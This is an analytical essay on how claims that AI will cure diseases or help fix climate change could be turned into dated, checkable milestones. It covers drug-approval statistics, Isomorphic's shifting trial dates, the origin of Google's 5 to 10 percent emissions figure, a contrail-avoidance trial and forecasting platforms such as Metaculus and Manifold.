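Suppose a developer claims that AI doubles a drug's chance of approval from 10 to 20 percent, and puts 40 candidates into trials. It should expect 8 approvals if the claim is true and 4 if it is false. If each drug succeeds or fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least 8 approvals is

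P(at least 8) = 1 − Σ C(40, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 7

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k drugs out of 40. This gives 0.04 when p is 10 percent and 0.56 when p is 20 percent. Success is therefore about 13 times as likely if the claim is true. The table shows what would happen to the opinion of someone who began with a 50 percent belief in the claim.

| Approvals required | Chance of success if AI makes no difference | Chance of success if AI doubles the rate | Belief after success | Belief after a miss |
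|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 percent | 84 percent | 80 percent | 17 percent |
| 8 | 4 percent | 56 percent | 93 percent | 31 percent |
| 10 | 0.5 percent | 27 percent | 98 percent | 42 percent |

Meeting a threshold of 8 approvals is strong evidence for the developer's claim, but missing it is only weak evidence against the claim, because a developer whose claim is true would still miss it 44 percent of the time. Missing a threshold of 6 would be stronger evidence against it. Better still, the developer could publish the exact number of approvals, so people can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

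The calculation depends on the baseline. A developer could fill its list with drugs for well-understood targets, which tend to fail less often. If such drugs ordinarily succeeded 15 percent of the time, the chance of at least 8 approvals without any help from AI would rise from 4 to 24 percent. The adjudicator should therefore compare the 40 candidates with ordinary drugs for similar diseases and equally familiar targets. The calculation also assumes that each drug succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful because one flaw in the AI system could cause many of its drugs to fail.

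Few companies have enough drugs to run this test alone. Insilico is one of the most prominent firms in the field, and only 13 of its molecules are cleared for human trials. With 13 drugs and a threshold of 3, success would be less than 4 times as likely under the developer's claim. Several companies could pool their candidates if they list every one in advance and don't quietly drop the failures.

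By the FDA's ranges, the three trial phases and the review take two and a half to seven and a half years, not counting gaps between them. If all 40 drugs entered trials in 2027, the outcomes for the slower ones might not be known until 2035 or later. Zasocitinib, whose target was already known, will have taken about seven years from the discovery of the compound to the FDA's decision.

An earlier milestone could count how many of the 40 reach Phase 3. About 9 would at the FDA's rates, and about 14 at the rates in the 2024 count. The result might be known in three or four years. But companies decide when to start Phase 3, so a developer could meet the target by pushing weak drugs forward. A better rule would count only drugs that beat placebo in a Phase 2 trial of a stated size, on a measure chosen beforehand.

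### Can AI speed up the trials?

Dario Amodei and others who expect cures within a decade think that trials can get much shorter. One reason, which Amodei gives in his 2024 essay, is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics partly supports this, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. A trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

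Enrolling fewer patients could save a lot of time, because companies often spend longer finding patients than treating them. Generate's asthma trials reportedly enrolled their first patient in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling 1,572 people in the first half of 2028. Enrolling a quarter as many at the same pace would take about seven months. Rentosertib's trial is expected to produce results 37 months after its first dose, though each patient takes the drug for only 12 months.

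Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, disagrees with Amodei about what causes the delay. Transformer reports her argument that raising the odds that a drug works doesn't speed up the process of proving it. A trial's endpoint, the result it measures, can take years to arrive. For example, doctors have to wait five years to learn whether cancer patients stay in remission that long.

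This limits the promises in Anthropic's investor video, which said cancer would last less than a decade from November 2026. If a Phase 3 trial takes two years to enrol its patients and follows the last of them for five, a drug would have to start Phase 3 by about the beginning of 2029 to have a result and an approval by the end of 2036. Phases 1 and 2 come first, so any drug that meets the deadline this way is probably in human trials already or will enter them very soon.

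Smaller trials also detect fewer side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 500, a trial that gives it to 200 people has a 67 percent chance of including no such case. With 50 people, the chance is 90 percent. Many patients with a fatal disease that has no treatment would accept that risk, but patients with psoriasis might not.

Amodei and Teslo agree that better endpoints would help. A biomarker is a sign in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that changes long before a patient recovers or dies. If a biomarker reliably predicted survival, doctors could stop a trial years earlier. AI might help to find one, but researchers would have to train it on data from human trials, which are still as slow as before. How much time AI can save depends on the disease. Psoriasis trials get their main result in 16 weeks, so there is little time to save, while in slow cancers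 the saving depends almost entirely on whether regulators will accept a substitute for survival. A useful milestone would be "The FDA accepts a new blood test as the main endpoint in a Phase 3 trial for early Alzheimer's by the end of 2030", because the two camps would give it quite different odds.

### Isomorphic's moving date

Hassabis, who leads Isomorphic Labs as well as Google DeepMind, has given the field one of its few dated goals. At Davos on 21 January 2025, he said that before the year was out Isomorphic would "hopefully" have drugs designed by AI "in clinical trials", and added "That's the plan", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025).

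No trial began that year. At Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). On 17 November, Isomorphic announced that it had raised another $5 billion. It still had no drug in human trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote that its laboratory results were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but it didn't repeat the date. MoveTheNeedle.news noted that the company didn't name the first drug it would test or say when anyone would take it.

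Hassabis said "hopefully", so he stated a goal and broke no commitment. Drug projects run late for many ordinary reasons, so the delay is poor evidence about whether AI can cure disease. It is better evidence of how reliable his forecasts are. In January 2025 he thought that trials were at most 11 months away, and 22 months later they had not started. Because he named a date, people can learn from the miss and reasonably add a year or more to the next date they hear from Isomorphic.

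The delay did no visible harm to Isomorphic. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, both after Hassabis had pushed back the date.

Even this goal was ambiguous. "In clinical trials" could mean that a regulator has approved a trial, that the trial appears in a public registry, or that a volunteer has taken the drug. The goal also left unclear whether a trial run by a partner such as Novartis would count. The wording "At least one person takes a drug that Isomorphic designed, in a registered trial, by 31 December 2026" would settle both points. Later milestones would be harder for the company to promise, because it aims to license its own drugs to others after early-stage trials (Fortune, 2025), and another firm would then decide how fast to go.

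### Milestones for money

A developer has far more control over what it spends. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). That money covers jobs and community programmes as well as disease.

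Both pledges are input milestones, and neither is complete. The $25 billion pledge has no end date and no stated share for disease. The money would last 25 years at $1 billion a year, and at $2.6 billion per drug it would pay for only nine or ten drugs.

The $1 billion pledge has a date, March 2027, but its wording has shifted. Taylor wrote that the foundation "expects" to invest the money, which is a forecast. In a later recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation called it a "goal" and said "we are well on our way". The notice didn't say how much the foundation had spent, so readers cannot tell whether it was $200 million or $900 million. "Invest" could also mean either promising money or paying it, and a foundation can announce a five-year grant today and pay most of it in 2031.

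The foundation could fix this by stating: "By 31 March 2027 we will have paid out at least $1 billion, including at least $400 million for research on disease, and we will publish a list of every grant by 30 June." Meeting that target would provide almost no evidence about whether AI can cure Alzheimer's, the foundation's first focus. But if no treatment appeared, people would know that lack of money was not the reason.

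### A ladder for one disease

In early 2027, a developer that wanted to make a serious promise about idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis could publish a series of milestones, from funding to patient survival. It would commit to the milestones it controls and give a probability for the others.

| Step | Milestone | Due | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer pays out $300 million for research on the disease, as its audited accounts show | End of 2028 | Commitment |
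| First trials | Three new drugs, each with a different target that AI proposed, reach their first human volunteers | End of 2029 | Commitment |
| Phase 2 | In a trial of at least 150 patients, one of the drugs preserves at least 100 millilitres more lung capacity than placebo over 26 weeks | End of 2032 | Goal |
| Phase 3 | Patients on one of the drugs have, on average, no less lung capacity after 52 weeks than at the start, and more than patients on the best approved drug | Mid-2036 | Forecast |
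| Approval | The American or European regulator approves that drug | Mid-2037 | Forecast |
| Survival | At least half of the patients diagnosed in 2038 are alive eight years later | End of 2046 | Forecast |

The trial registries would supply the evidence for the middle steps, and national patient registries would supply it for the last step. Three lung specialists with no financial tie to the developer could decide unclear cases, including whether AI proposed the targets.

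Ordinary success rates provide a baseline for the forecasts. Among three typical drugs, the chance that at least one gets past Phase 2 is about 55 percent, so reaching that step would not be very impressive. The chance that at least one gets through Phase 3 is about one in six. A developer that believes AI doubles each drug's chance of success should forecast about one in three, or somewhat less for this milestone, because completely halting the decline is harder than an ordinary pass. A developer unwilling to publish a number above one in six doesn't expect its AI to make much difference.

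The Phase 3 threshold makes these milestones more demanding than a promise of one more useful drug. Approved treatments already slow the loss of lung capacity, so a claimed cure should at least stop it. The comparison must also be with the best drug approved at the time. If rentosertib succeeds in 2029, it may become that drug, and the developer's own candidates would have to beat it.

If AI helps doctors read lung scans and find the disease two years earlier, patients will live two years longer after diagnosis even if they die no later than they otherwise would have. The registries should therefore compare survival among patients who had the same lung capacity at diagnosis. The result still won't be known until the end of 2046, ten years after the deadline in Anthropic's investor video, because it depends on whether people diagnosed in 2038 live for eight years.

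## How could "AI will help solve climate change" be given dates and numbers?

Sam Altman's prediction that AI will help with "fixing the climate" has neither a number nor a deadline. Google has promoted the claim that AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) traced Google's claim to a consultancy's blog post.

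The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equal to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming) in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Google's claim therefore means a cut of 2.9 to 5.8 billion tonnes a year. UNEP expects emissions to fall by 5 to 8 percent between 2025 and 2030 if every country keeps its current climate pledges, so the cut Google says AI could achieve is about as large as the one all the world's governments have promised.

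### Where the number came from

The post that Joshi found is *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, published by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2021. In it, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5 to 10 percent. They applied this range to global emissions, then about 53 billion tonnes, and estimated a cut of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions".

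Neither of the two clients BCG describes cut its emissions by as much as 5 percent. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3 percent, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. BCG expected larger cuts of 5 to 10 percent across the steel industry, because this company was already unusually efficient. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5 percent, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. Those figures imply total emissions of about 350,000 tonnes, which is very little for a "major European" oil company, so the percentage probably covers just part of its operations.

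Even if BCG's other clients did better, their results are a poor guide to how much AI could cut emissions worldwide. The post argues that large companies are especially well placed to benefit from AI because they have the most data. Many emissions come from small farms, homes and cleared forests, which have no centrally controlled operations for AI to improve.

The claim grew as people repeated it. In a 2022 article that SwissCognitive (2022) republished, BCG still described the figure as a share of "an organization's carbon footprint". The 2030 deadline appeared in November 2023 in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), a report that BCG says Google commissioned and co-wrote. The report cited the 2021 post as a study that estimated cuts "by 2030", but the post gave no date for the cuts and used 2030 mainly for the money that companies could make.

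The 2023 report said only that AI "has the potential to unlock insights that could help mitigate" the emissions. A month later, Google's sustainability chief and BCG's chair promoted the figure in Fortune, and BCG's summary of their article shortened the wording to "AI could mitigate". Google used the number again in its 2024 environmental report, which also showed that its own emissions had risen 48 percent since 2019, according to The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*. Joshi also found it in an April 2025 Google policy paper aimed at the European Union.

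Despite its number and date, the claim cannot be proved wrong. If AI has cut almost no emissions by the end of 2030, Google can say that the potential existed and nobody used it. The 2023 report also defines AI very broadly. It includes "advanced analytics", meaning mathematical and statistical techniques, so a program that adjusts a building's heating could count. But the estimate leaves out breakthroughs such as better batteries or nuclear fusion, so AI's eventual effect could be larger.

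### Joshi's audit

Joshi also examined how well companies and institutions support such claims in general. Six campaign and advocacy groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., commissioned the work. They oppose the rapid expansion of data centres, so they had an interest in the result. Joshi has published his data, so others can check his judgments.

He searched for prominent documents arguing that AI's benefits for the climate would outweigh its harms, and chose eight. Two are chapters of a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Four come from Microsoft or its staff, one is Google's 2025 environmental report, and one is a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. None comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the audit did not test Altman's claims.

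In September and October 2025, Joshi collected every statement in these documents that an AI technology would reduce emissions. He found 154 claims, including some that mentioned only greater efficiency or cheaper clean technology. He counted 18 claims about adapting to climate change separately. He then recorded the strongest kind of source each claim cited, but did not examine the mathematical models behind the global estimates.

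| Strongest source cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic paper | 26 percent |
| Company website or report | 29 percent |
| News outlet, government, NGO or unpublished academic paper | 8 percent |
| None | 36 percent |

Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA wrote that AI had cut fuel use across Carnival's cruise fleet by 5 percent, but its source was a website called Sailor Speaks that names no human authors.

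The campaign groups announced the audit, for example in CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, with the headline that 74 percent of "industry's claims" were "unproven". That figure covers every claim that did not cite a published academic paper, including claims that cite company measurements or government reports, some of which may be accurate. Joshi graded the type of source and did not test whether each claim was true, so a claim among the other 26 percent could still be false. The word "industry" is also imprecise, since many of the claims come from the IEA. An accurate headline would have been "74 percent of claims cite no published academic research".

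Joshi also sorted the 154 claims by type of AI. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, concerned consumer generative AI such as ChatGPT, and one of those was about a tool that helps programmers write code faster. The other 150 concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as software that predicts wind speeds or finds trees in satellite images. He included narrow generative systems in this group, even chatbots trained only on climate reports, so another definition might make the split less sharp. He found no case in which consumer chatbots had led to a large, verifiable cut in emissions. This is striking because the documents were written to promote AI's benefits, but a sample of eight documents cannot rule out such cases.

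Google replied that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

### Why avoided emissions are hard to verify

Because avoided emissions involve a counterfactual, they are always an estimate:

avoided emissions = expected emissions without AI − actual emissions with AI

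The emissions saving from an AI tool depends on what would have happened without it. In its 2025 environmental report, Google credited its Solar API, which uses AI to map how much sunlight roofs receive, with helping partners to reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the total saving from the solar panels installed with the tool's help. The tool would be responsible for all of it only if nobody would have installed any of those panels otherwise. If 90 percent of the buyers would have gone ahead anyway, the tool saved 0.6 million tonnes.

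Several companies can also claim the same avoided emissions. The panels' manufacturer, their installer and the mapping company all helped, so each could report the full 6 million tonnes. Their reports would add up to 18 million tonnes, though at most 6 million were avoided.

Savings can also lead people to use more energy, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI finds routes that use 5 percent less fuel per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper. If people then drive 2 percent further, fuel use falls by only about 3 percent. AI can also raise emissions by helping to extract fossil fuels. The IEA estimates that AI could increase technically recoverable oil and gas by 5 percent, according to Disroot's *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*. The IEA still thinks that AI's potential emissions savings in the energy sector far exceed the emissions from its electricity use, even with rebound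 effects, provided governments and companies create the right conditions.

Finally, the word "AI" covers systems that use very different amounts of electricity. Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A small model that forecasts wind power could therefore provide the benefit a company claims while chatbots use most of the electricity. David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, objects to presenting the two as inseparable: "We can have the former without the latter."

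### A project with a control group

Some projects have much better evidence. Contrails, the lines of ice cloud that form behind aircraft, warm the planet, especially at night. Sankar, Dean and colleagues worked with American Airlines and Google to test a way to prevent them (*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, 2026).

A machine-learning system forecast where contrails would form. For 17 weeks in 2025, the researchers randomly assigned the airline's routes from the United States to Europe to a treatment or a control group, and redrew the groups every two to three weeks. When they expected a treatment flight to cause substantial warming, the planning software offered an alternative route to the dispatcher, the person who plans the flight from the ground. Dispatchers could ignore it. After the trial, another AI system searched satellite images for each flight's contrails.

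The 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group produced 11.6 percent less contrail per kilometre than the control flights. Dispatchers chose the alternative plan for only 190 of them, and crews flew 112 of those as planned. On those 112, the reduction was 62 percent. The researchers also compared those flights with the routes they would probably have taken otherwise, and got an expected reduction of 49 percent.

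A company could accurately advertise a reduction of 12, 49 or 62 percent. A promise about a whole airline should use the smallest, which includes flights whose dispatchers ignored the plan. Even 12 percent may be too high, because a reduction of about 30 percent on the 190 flights with alternative plans would lower the group's total by less than 5 percent. Chance or differences between the routes may explain the rest. The researchers assigned whole routes, but their statistical test treated each flight as if it had been assigned separately, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

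Employees of Google and American Airlines helped run the study, so the companies were partly evaluating their own work. But they set the end date in advance and defined the groups before seeing the satellite results.

Assuming 5,000 kilometres per flight and using the researchers' own conversion from warming to carbon dioxide, the trial saved the equivalent of at most about 2,300 tonnes, compared with the billions of tonnes that AI is claimed to be able to cut. Contrail avoidance could expand a great deal. Matias and Brandt (2023), in *Accelerating climate action with AI*, put the warming from contrails at more than half that from jet fuel. If jet fuel emits about a billion tonnes a year, cutting contrails by 62 percent on every flight in the world would save the equivalent of 0.3 billion tonnes or a little more, roughly a tenth of the low end of Google's claim.

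Strictly speaking, avoiding contrails would not count towards the claim, because contrails are clouds and UNEP's total of 58.4 billion tonnes covers only greenhouse gases. Yet Matias and Brandt used contrail avoidance as an example when they announced the 5 to 10 percent figure for Google.

### How much does AI itself emit?

In its latest projection, from November 2026, the IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026).

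These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's emissions in 2030. Joshi cites an IEA estimate, which the agency calls highly uncertain, that AI accounted for about 15 percent of data centres' demand. Applying that share to 2025 demand gives 73 terawatt-hours. Adding three quarters of the expected increase, or 386 terawatt-hours, brings the total to about 460 in 2030. If each kilowatt-hour causes 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly the world average, AI's electricity would emit about 0.2 billion tonnes that year. Making the chips and constructing the buildings would add more.

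| Quantity | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI's potential savings in 2030, according to Google | 2,900 to 5,800 |
| Emissions from AI's electricity in 2030, by the estimate above | About 200 |
| AI's emissions in 2025, as estimated by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao and cited by Joshi | 33 to 80 |
| Google's estimate of savings from five of its AI products in 2024 | 26 |
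| Yearly savings at BCG's steelmaker | 0.23 |
| Savings from the contrail trial | At most 0.0023 |

The figure for Google's products comes from SDG News' *Google's 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* (2025). Even if the figure is accurate, it is less than 1 percent of the low end of Google's claim for the world.

If the 5 to 10 percent claim were true, AI's own emissions of 0.2 billion tonnes would only reduce the savings from 2.9 billion tonnes to 2.7 billion. Cutting global emissions by 0.35 percent would be enough to offset the emissions from AI's electricity. The argument between Google and its critics therefore depends mostly on the size of the savings, which is the number with the weakest evidence.

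### A milestone for net emissions

Global emissions cannot settle the matter. UNEP's estimate for 2025 is only 0.16 billion tonnes below its estimate for 2024, and the uncertainty is too great to say whether emissions really fell. If they do fall by 5 percent by 2030, the cause could be solar panels, a recession or AI. A developer should therefore add up the savings from individual projects and subtract what its own AI emits:

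net savings = credited savings from all projects − emissions from the developer's AI

Suppose a developer reports that its products avoided 30 million tonnes of emissions. Control groups show that 60 percent of this reduction would have happened anyway, which leaves 12 million. Rebound effects cancel a quarter of that, leaving 9 million, and the developer's partners can fairly claim a third of the remainder, leaving 6 million. If the developer's AI used 20 terawatt-hours of electricity at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it emitted 8 million tonnes, so the developer has added a net 2 million tonnes to the atmosphere.

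A large developer could make this commitment:

> In 2030, our AI will save at least 10 million tonnes of greenhouse gases more than it emits.

The detailed terms would have to deal with each of the problems above.

| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Projects | Only those on a public list by the end of 2028 count, and the developer cannot remove any later |
| Baseline | Each project has a randomised control group or, where that is impossible, a baseline published before it starts |
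| People who ignore the tool | They stay in the results |
| Double counting | Partners agree in writing how to divide each project's savings, and the shares cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Rebound | Projects measure total fuel or electricity use as well as use per kilometre or per product |
| Fossil fuels | The developer subtracts the extra emissions from any AI service it sells for finding or extracting oil, gas or coal |
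| AI's emissions | All electricity for training and running its models, including in rented data centres, at the local grid's emission rate; certificates for renewable power do not reduce the total; chips and buildings count too |
| Type of AI | The developer reports savings and emissions separately for general-purpose models and for narrower systems |
| Contrails | The developer reports them separately and does not count them towards the 10 million tonnes |
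| Unclear cases | If the 95 percent confidence interval for net savings includes zero, the developer has missed the milestone |
| Judge | An auditor with no other business with the developer publishes the result and the data by 30 September 2031 |

Ten million tonnes is a low target if Google's claim is right. If AI saved 2.9 billion tonnes a year, a developer responsible for 1 percent of that would save 29 million. Missing the target would therefore be more informative than meeting it, as with the easy target for AI tutors.

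Developers could fairly object that these rules undercount their benefits. A company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know everything its customers do with it, so the count would leave out an engineer who used a chatbot to design a better heat pump. But it would also leave out uses that could raise emissions, such as planning a coal mine. A developer that believes the uncounted benefits are large could pay for a survey of a random sample of business customers and publish the estimate beside the audited figure.

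The developer would also need earlier milestones, since the audited result would not arrive until 2031. For contrails, it could aim for a 30 percent reduction across all eligible flights at three airlines in 2028, including flights whose dispatchers reject the new route. Better forecasts alone would probably not achieve this, because dispatchers in the trial accepted the alternative plan for only 15 percent of flights. They told the researchers that they disliked plans with mid-flight climbs and descents and used the alternative plans less when they were busy.

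## What can forecasting platforms add?

If an AI company promised to cut contrails by 30 percent at three airlines in 2028, most people wouldn't know whether that was ambitious. The company would know much more, but it benefits from making its targets sound hard. Forecasting platforms, where people estimate the likelihood of events and are later scored for accuracy, can provide a second opinion that the company doesn't control.

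### How Metaculus handles a question

The forecasting platform Metaculus lets any registered user propose a question, which moderators then edit. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, name an authoritative data source, and explain what happens if that source stops publishing. The wording must also pass the clairvoyant test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking for clarification. After forecasting opens, Metaculus discourages edits and typically lists any changes on the question's page.

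Forecasters enter a probability, or a spread of probabilities if the answer is a number or a date, and can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus combines their answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people put a drug's chance of approval at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90 percent. Ignoring the weights, the median is 20 percent and the average is 31 percent, because the 90 percent forecast raises the average but has little effect on the median.

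Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means declaring the answer. They mark it "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. In either case, nobody receives a score.

Metaculus usually rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Working out whether a developer's AI saved more emissions than it caused would take far longer. But if the developer has appointed an auditor who will publish the answer, the administrator only has to look it up. Naming an adjudicator therefore makes a milestone easier to forecast as well as to check.

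### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the square of the difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality* gives a simple example. The crowd put a 1 percent chance on the American drug regulator authorising a device that used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, by 31 March 2026. The regulator didn't authorise one, so the crowd scored (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001. Someone who had said 30 percent would have scored 0.09. If the regulator had authorised one, the crowd would have scored 0.98 and the other forecaster 0.49.

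The formula rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports f should expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is lowest when f equals p. An executive who privately gives a cure a 20 percent chance but announces 90 percent should expect a score of 0.65, compared with 0.16 for telling the truth.

Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports that the platform averaged 0.127 across all its yes-or-no questions but 0.210 on those about AI. A forecaster who always said 85 percent and was right 85 percent of the time would score about 0.127, and one who did the same at 70 percent would score 0.21. Metaculus disputes the criticism that its AI forecasts are little better than chance, and it found that they clearly beat simple baselines. The margin is much smaller,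 however, than for its forecasts on other subjects.

Luck also makes individual forecasters hard to judge. If events have a true probability of 70 percent, it takes more than 300 of them to reliably distinguish a forecaster who says 70 percent from one who says 60. Two or three missed dates are therefore too few to measure a chief executive's skill at forecasting.

### Play money and real money

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 38 cents, the price implies roughly a 38 percent chance of the event. Traders who think the true chance is higher can buy, which pushes the price up.

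Manifold uses play money and lets users write their own questions, with an attitude that *AI safety forecasting questions* describes as "anything goes". This makes it easy to find a market on almost any claim about AI, but the questions are often loosely worded. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, which gives traders a stronger reason to do research.

Real-money contracts can still be vaguely worded. Solflare's *Will the FDA approve a cure for Type 1 diabetes before 2033?*, priced at 38 percent, pays if the regulator "approves a cure", but its rules don't define a cure. They also bar anyone with important non-public information from trading. In a market on a developer's milestone, such a rule would protect other traders but exclude the employees who know most about whether the company will meet it.

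### What people have forecast about AI's benefits

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI with the range of human abilities. By default, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. The subjects include deaths from infectious disease and the share of people in extreme poverty.

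Other questions are closer to the developers' own claims. Metaculus has one on whether age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US will fall by at least 50 percent before 2051. Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman* lists a Manifold market on whether all diseases will be cured by November 2034, around the end of the ten-year period Demis Hassabis mentioned on *60 Minutes*.

Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* has more detailed criteria. The drug company must credit AI with key steps in the discovery or treatment. The illness must affect at least a million people, have no existing cure, and either shorten life significantly or be extremely debilitating. The treatment must cure more than half of patients without continuing doses, and approval must come before 2030. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* required only that "non-human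 agents" had done a significant portion of the design, and a trader soon asked what counted.

| Subject | Platform | Forecast | People forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the first general AI system | Metaculus | November 2030 | About 1,900 |
| Yearly deaths from infectious disease, five years after AGI | Metaculus | 70.7 per 100,000 people | 14 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty, five years after AGI | Metaculus | 6.47 percent | 35 |
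| Global carbon emissions, five years after AGI | Metaculus | 32.1 billion tonnes | 23 |
| American cancer death rate at least halves before 2051 | Metaculus | 47 percent | 27 |
| All diseases cured by November 2034 | Manifold | 4 percent | 15 |
| AI-developed cure approved before 2030 | Manifold | 55 percent | 113 |
| AI-designed drug approved by the end of 2025 | Manifold | 14 percent | 33 |

Most of these forecasts are far more pessimistic than the developers' claims. Metaculus forecasters expect a population of 8.79 billion five years after AGI. At the death rate they forecast, about 6.2 million people a year would die from infectious disease. They also expect the world to still emit 32 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which would mean the climate had not been fixed.

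The cancer forecast is modest too. If the American death rate keeps falling by 2 percent a year, it will drop by about 40 percent between 2026 and 2051. Forecasters gave roughly even odds that it will halve in that time, which would take a slightly faster fall of 2.7 percent a year. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay that a 95 percent fall was possible within a decade of powerful AI.

The 55 percent forecast for an AI-developed cure is the exception, and it is hard to believe. A trader on Manifold objected that any drug approved by the deadline "needs to be discovered already", because trials take so long. The three AI-designed drugs closest to approval are for psoriasis, asthma and lung scarring, and none is a complete cure.

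Small crowds also leave mistakes uncorrected. Manifold's *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2032?* links to markets asking the same question for other years. One gave a cure before 2035 a 33 percent chance, while another gave a cure before 2036 only 27 percent. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any cure found before 2035 is also found before 2036. Any trader could have profited from the error, so few people were probably paying attention.

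Few of the questions isolate AI's contribution. The American cancer death rate, for example, could halve because people smoke less. Manifold's *Will Cancer Be Ranked 4th or Lower Among the Leading Causes* warns that changes in the population could strongly influence the result, whatever happens to treatment.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Many benefit claims depend on powerful AI arriving first, so a single probability hides what people disagree about. Suppose the question is whether doctors will have a drug that halts idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis by 2035. The overall probability is

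P(drug) = P(AI) × P(drug | AI) + P(no AI) × P(drug | no AI)

where "AI" means that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028.

| Forecaster | Powerful AI by 2028 | Drug by 2035 if it arrives | Drug by 2035 if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | 42 percent |
| Doubts the AI | 20 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Doubts the medicine | 80 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |

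Conditional questions show why the two sceptics, who both forecast 18 percent, disagree with the optimist. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the sceptic who doubted that it would should raise their forecast to 50 percent, matching the optimist's, while the one who doubted the medical benefits should rise only to 20 percent.

Metaculus builds conditional questions from two existing yes-or-no questions, here "Will powerful AI arrive by 2028?" and "Will there be such a drug by 2035?" Forecasters answer the second question twice, once assuming a yes to the first and once assuming a no. When the first question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption was false, and it scores the other once the second question resolves. The condition therefore needs its own clear definition, date and judge.

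A conditional forecast is annulled if its condition isn't met, so a developer could promise large benefits if AGI arrives by 2028, knowing that its forecast can't be scored if AGI doesn't arrive. The developer should also publish how likely it thinks the condition is and what it forecasts if the condition isn't met.

Setting a deadline relative to AGI's arrival causes a different problem. Between two snapshots taken in 2026, Metaculus' median date for general AI moved from February 2033 to November 2030, so "five years after AGI" moved from 2038 to 2035. Metaculus' *What will be the global annual death rate (per 100,000 people)* uses fixed years and doesn't assume AGI, so anyone comparing the infectious-disease forecast with it would first have to choose a year. A question with fixed dates, such as "If powerful AI arrives by 2028, will X happen by 2035?", avoids this problem.

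### What an expert panel expects

Expert panels avoid low participation by recruiting forecasters directly. The largest on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Over three years, it is surveying more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding records, and 1,400 members of the public, usually monthly. The experts who answered the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

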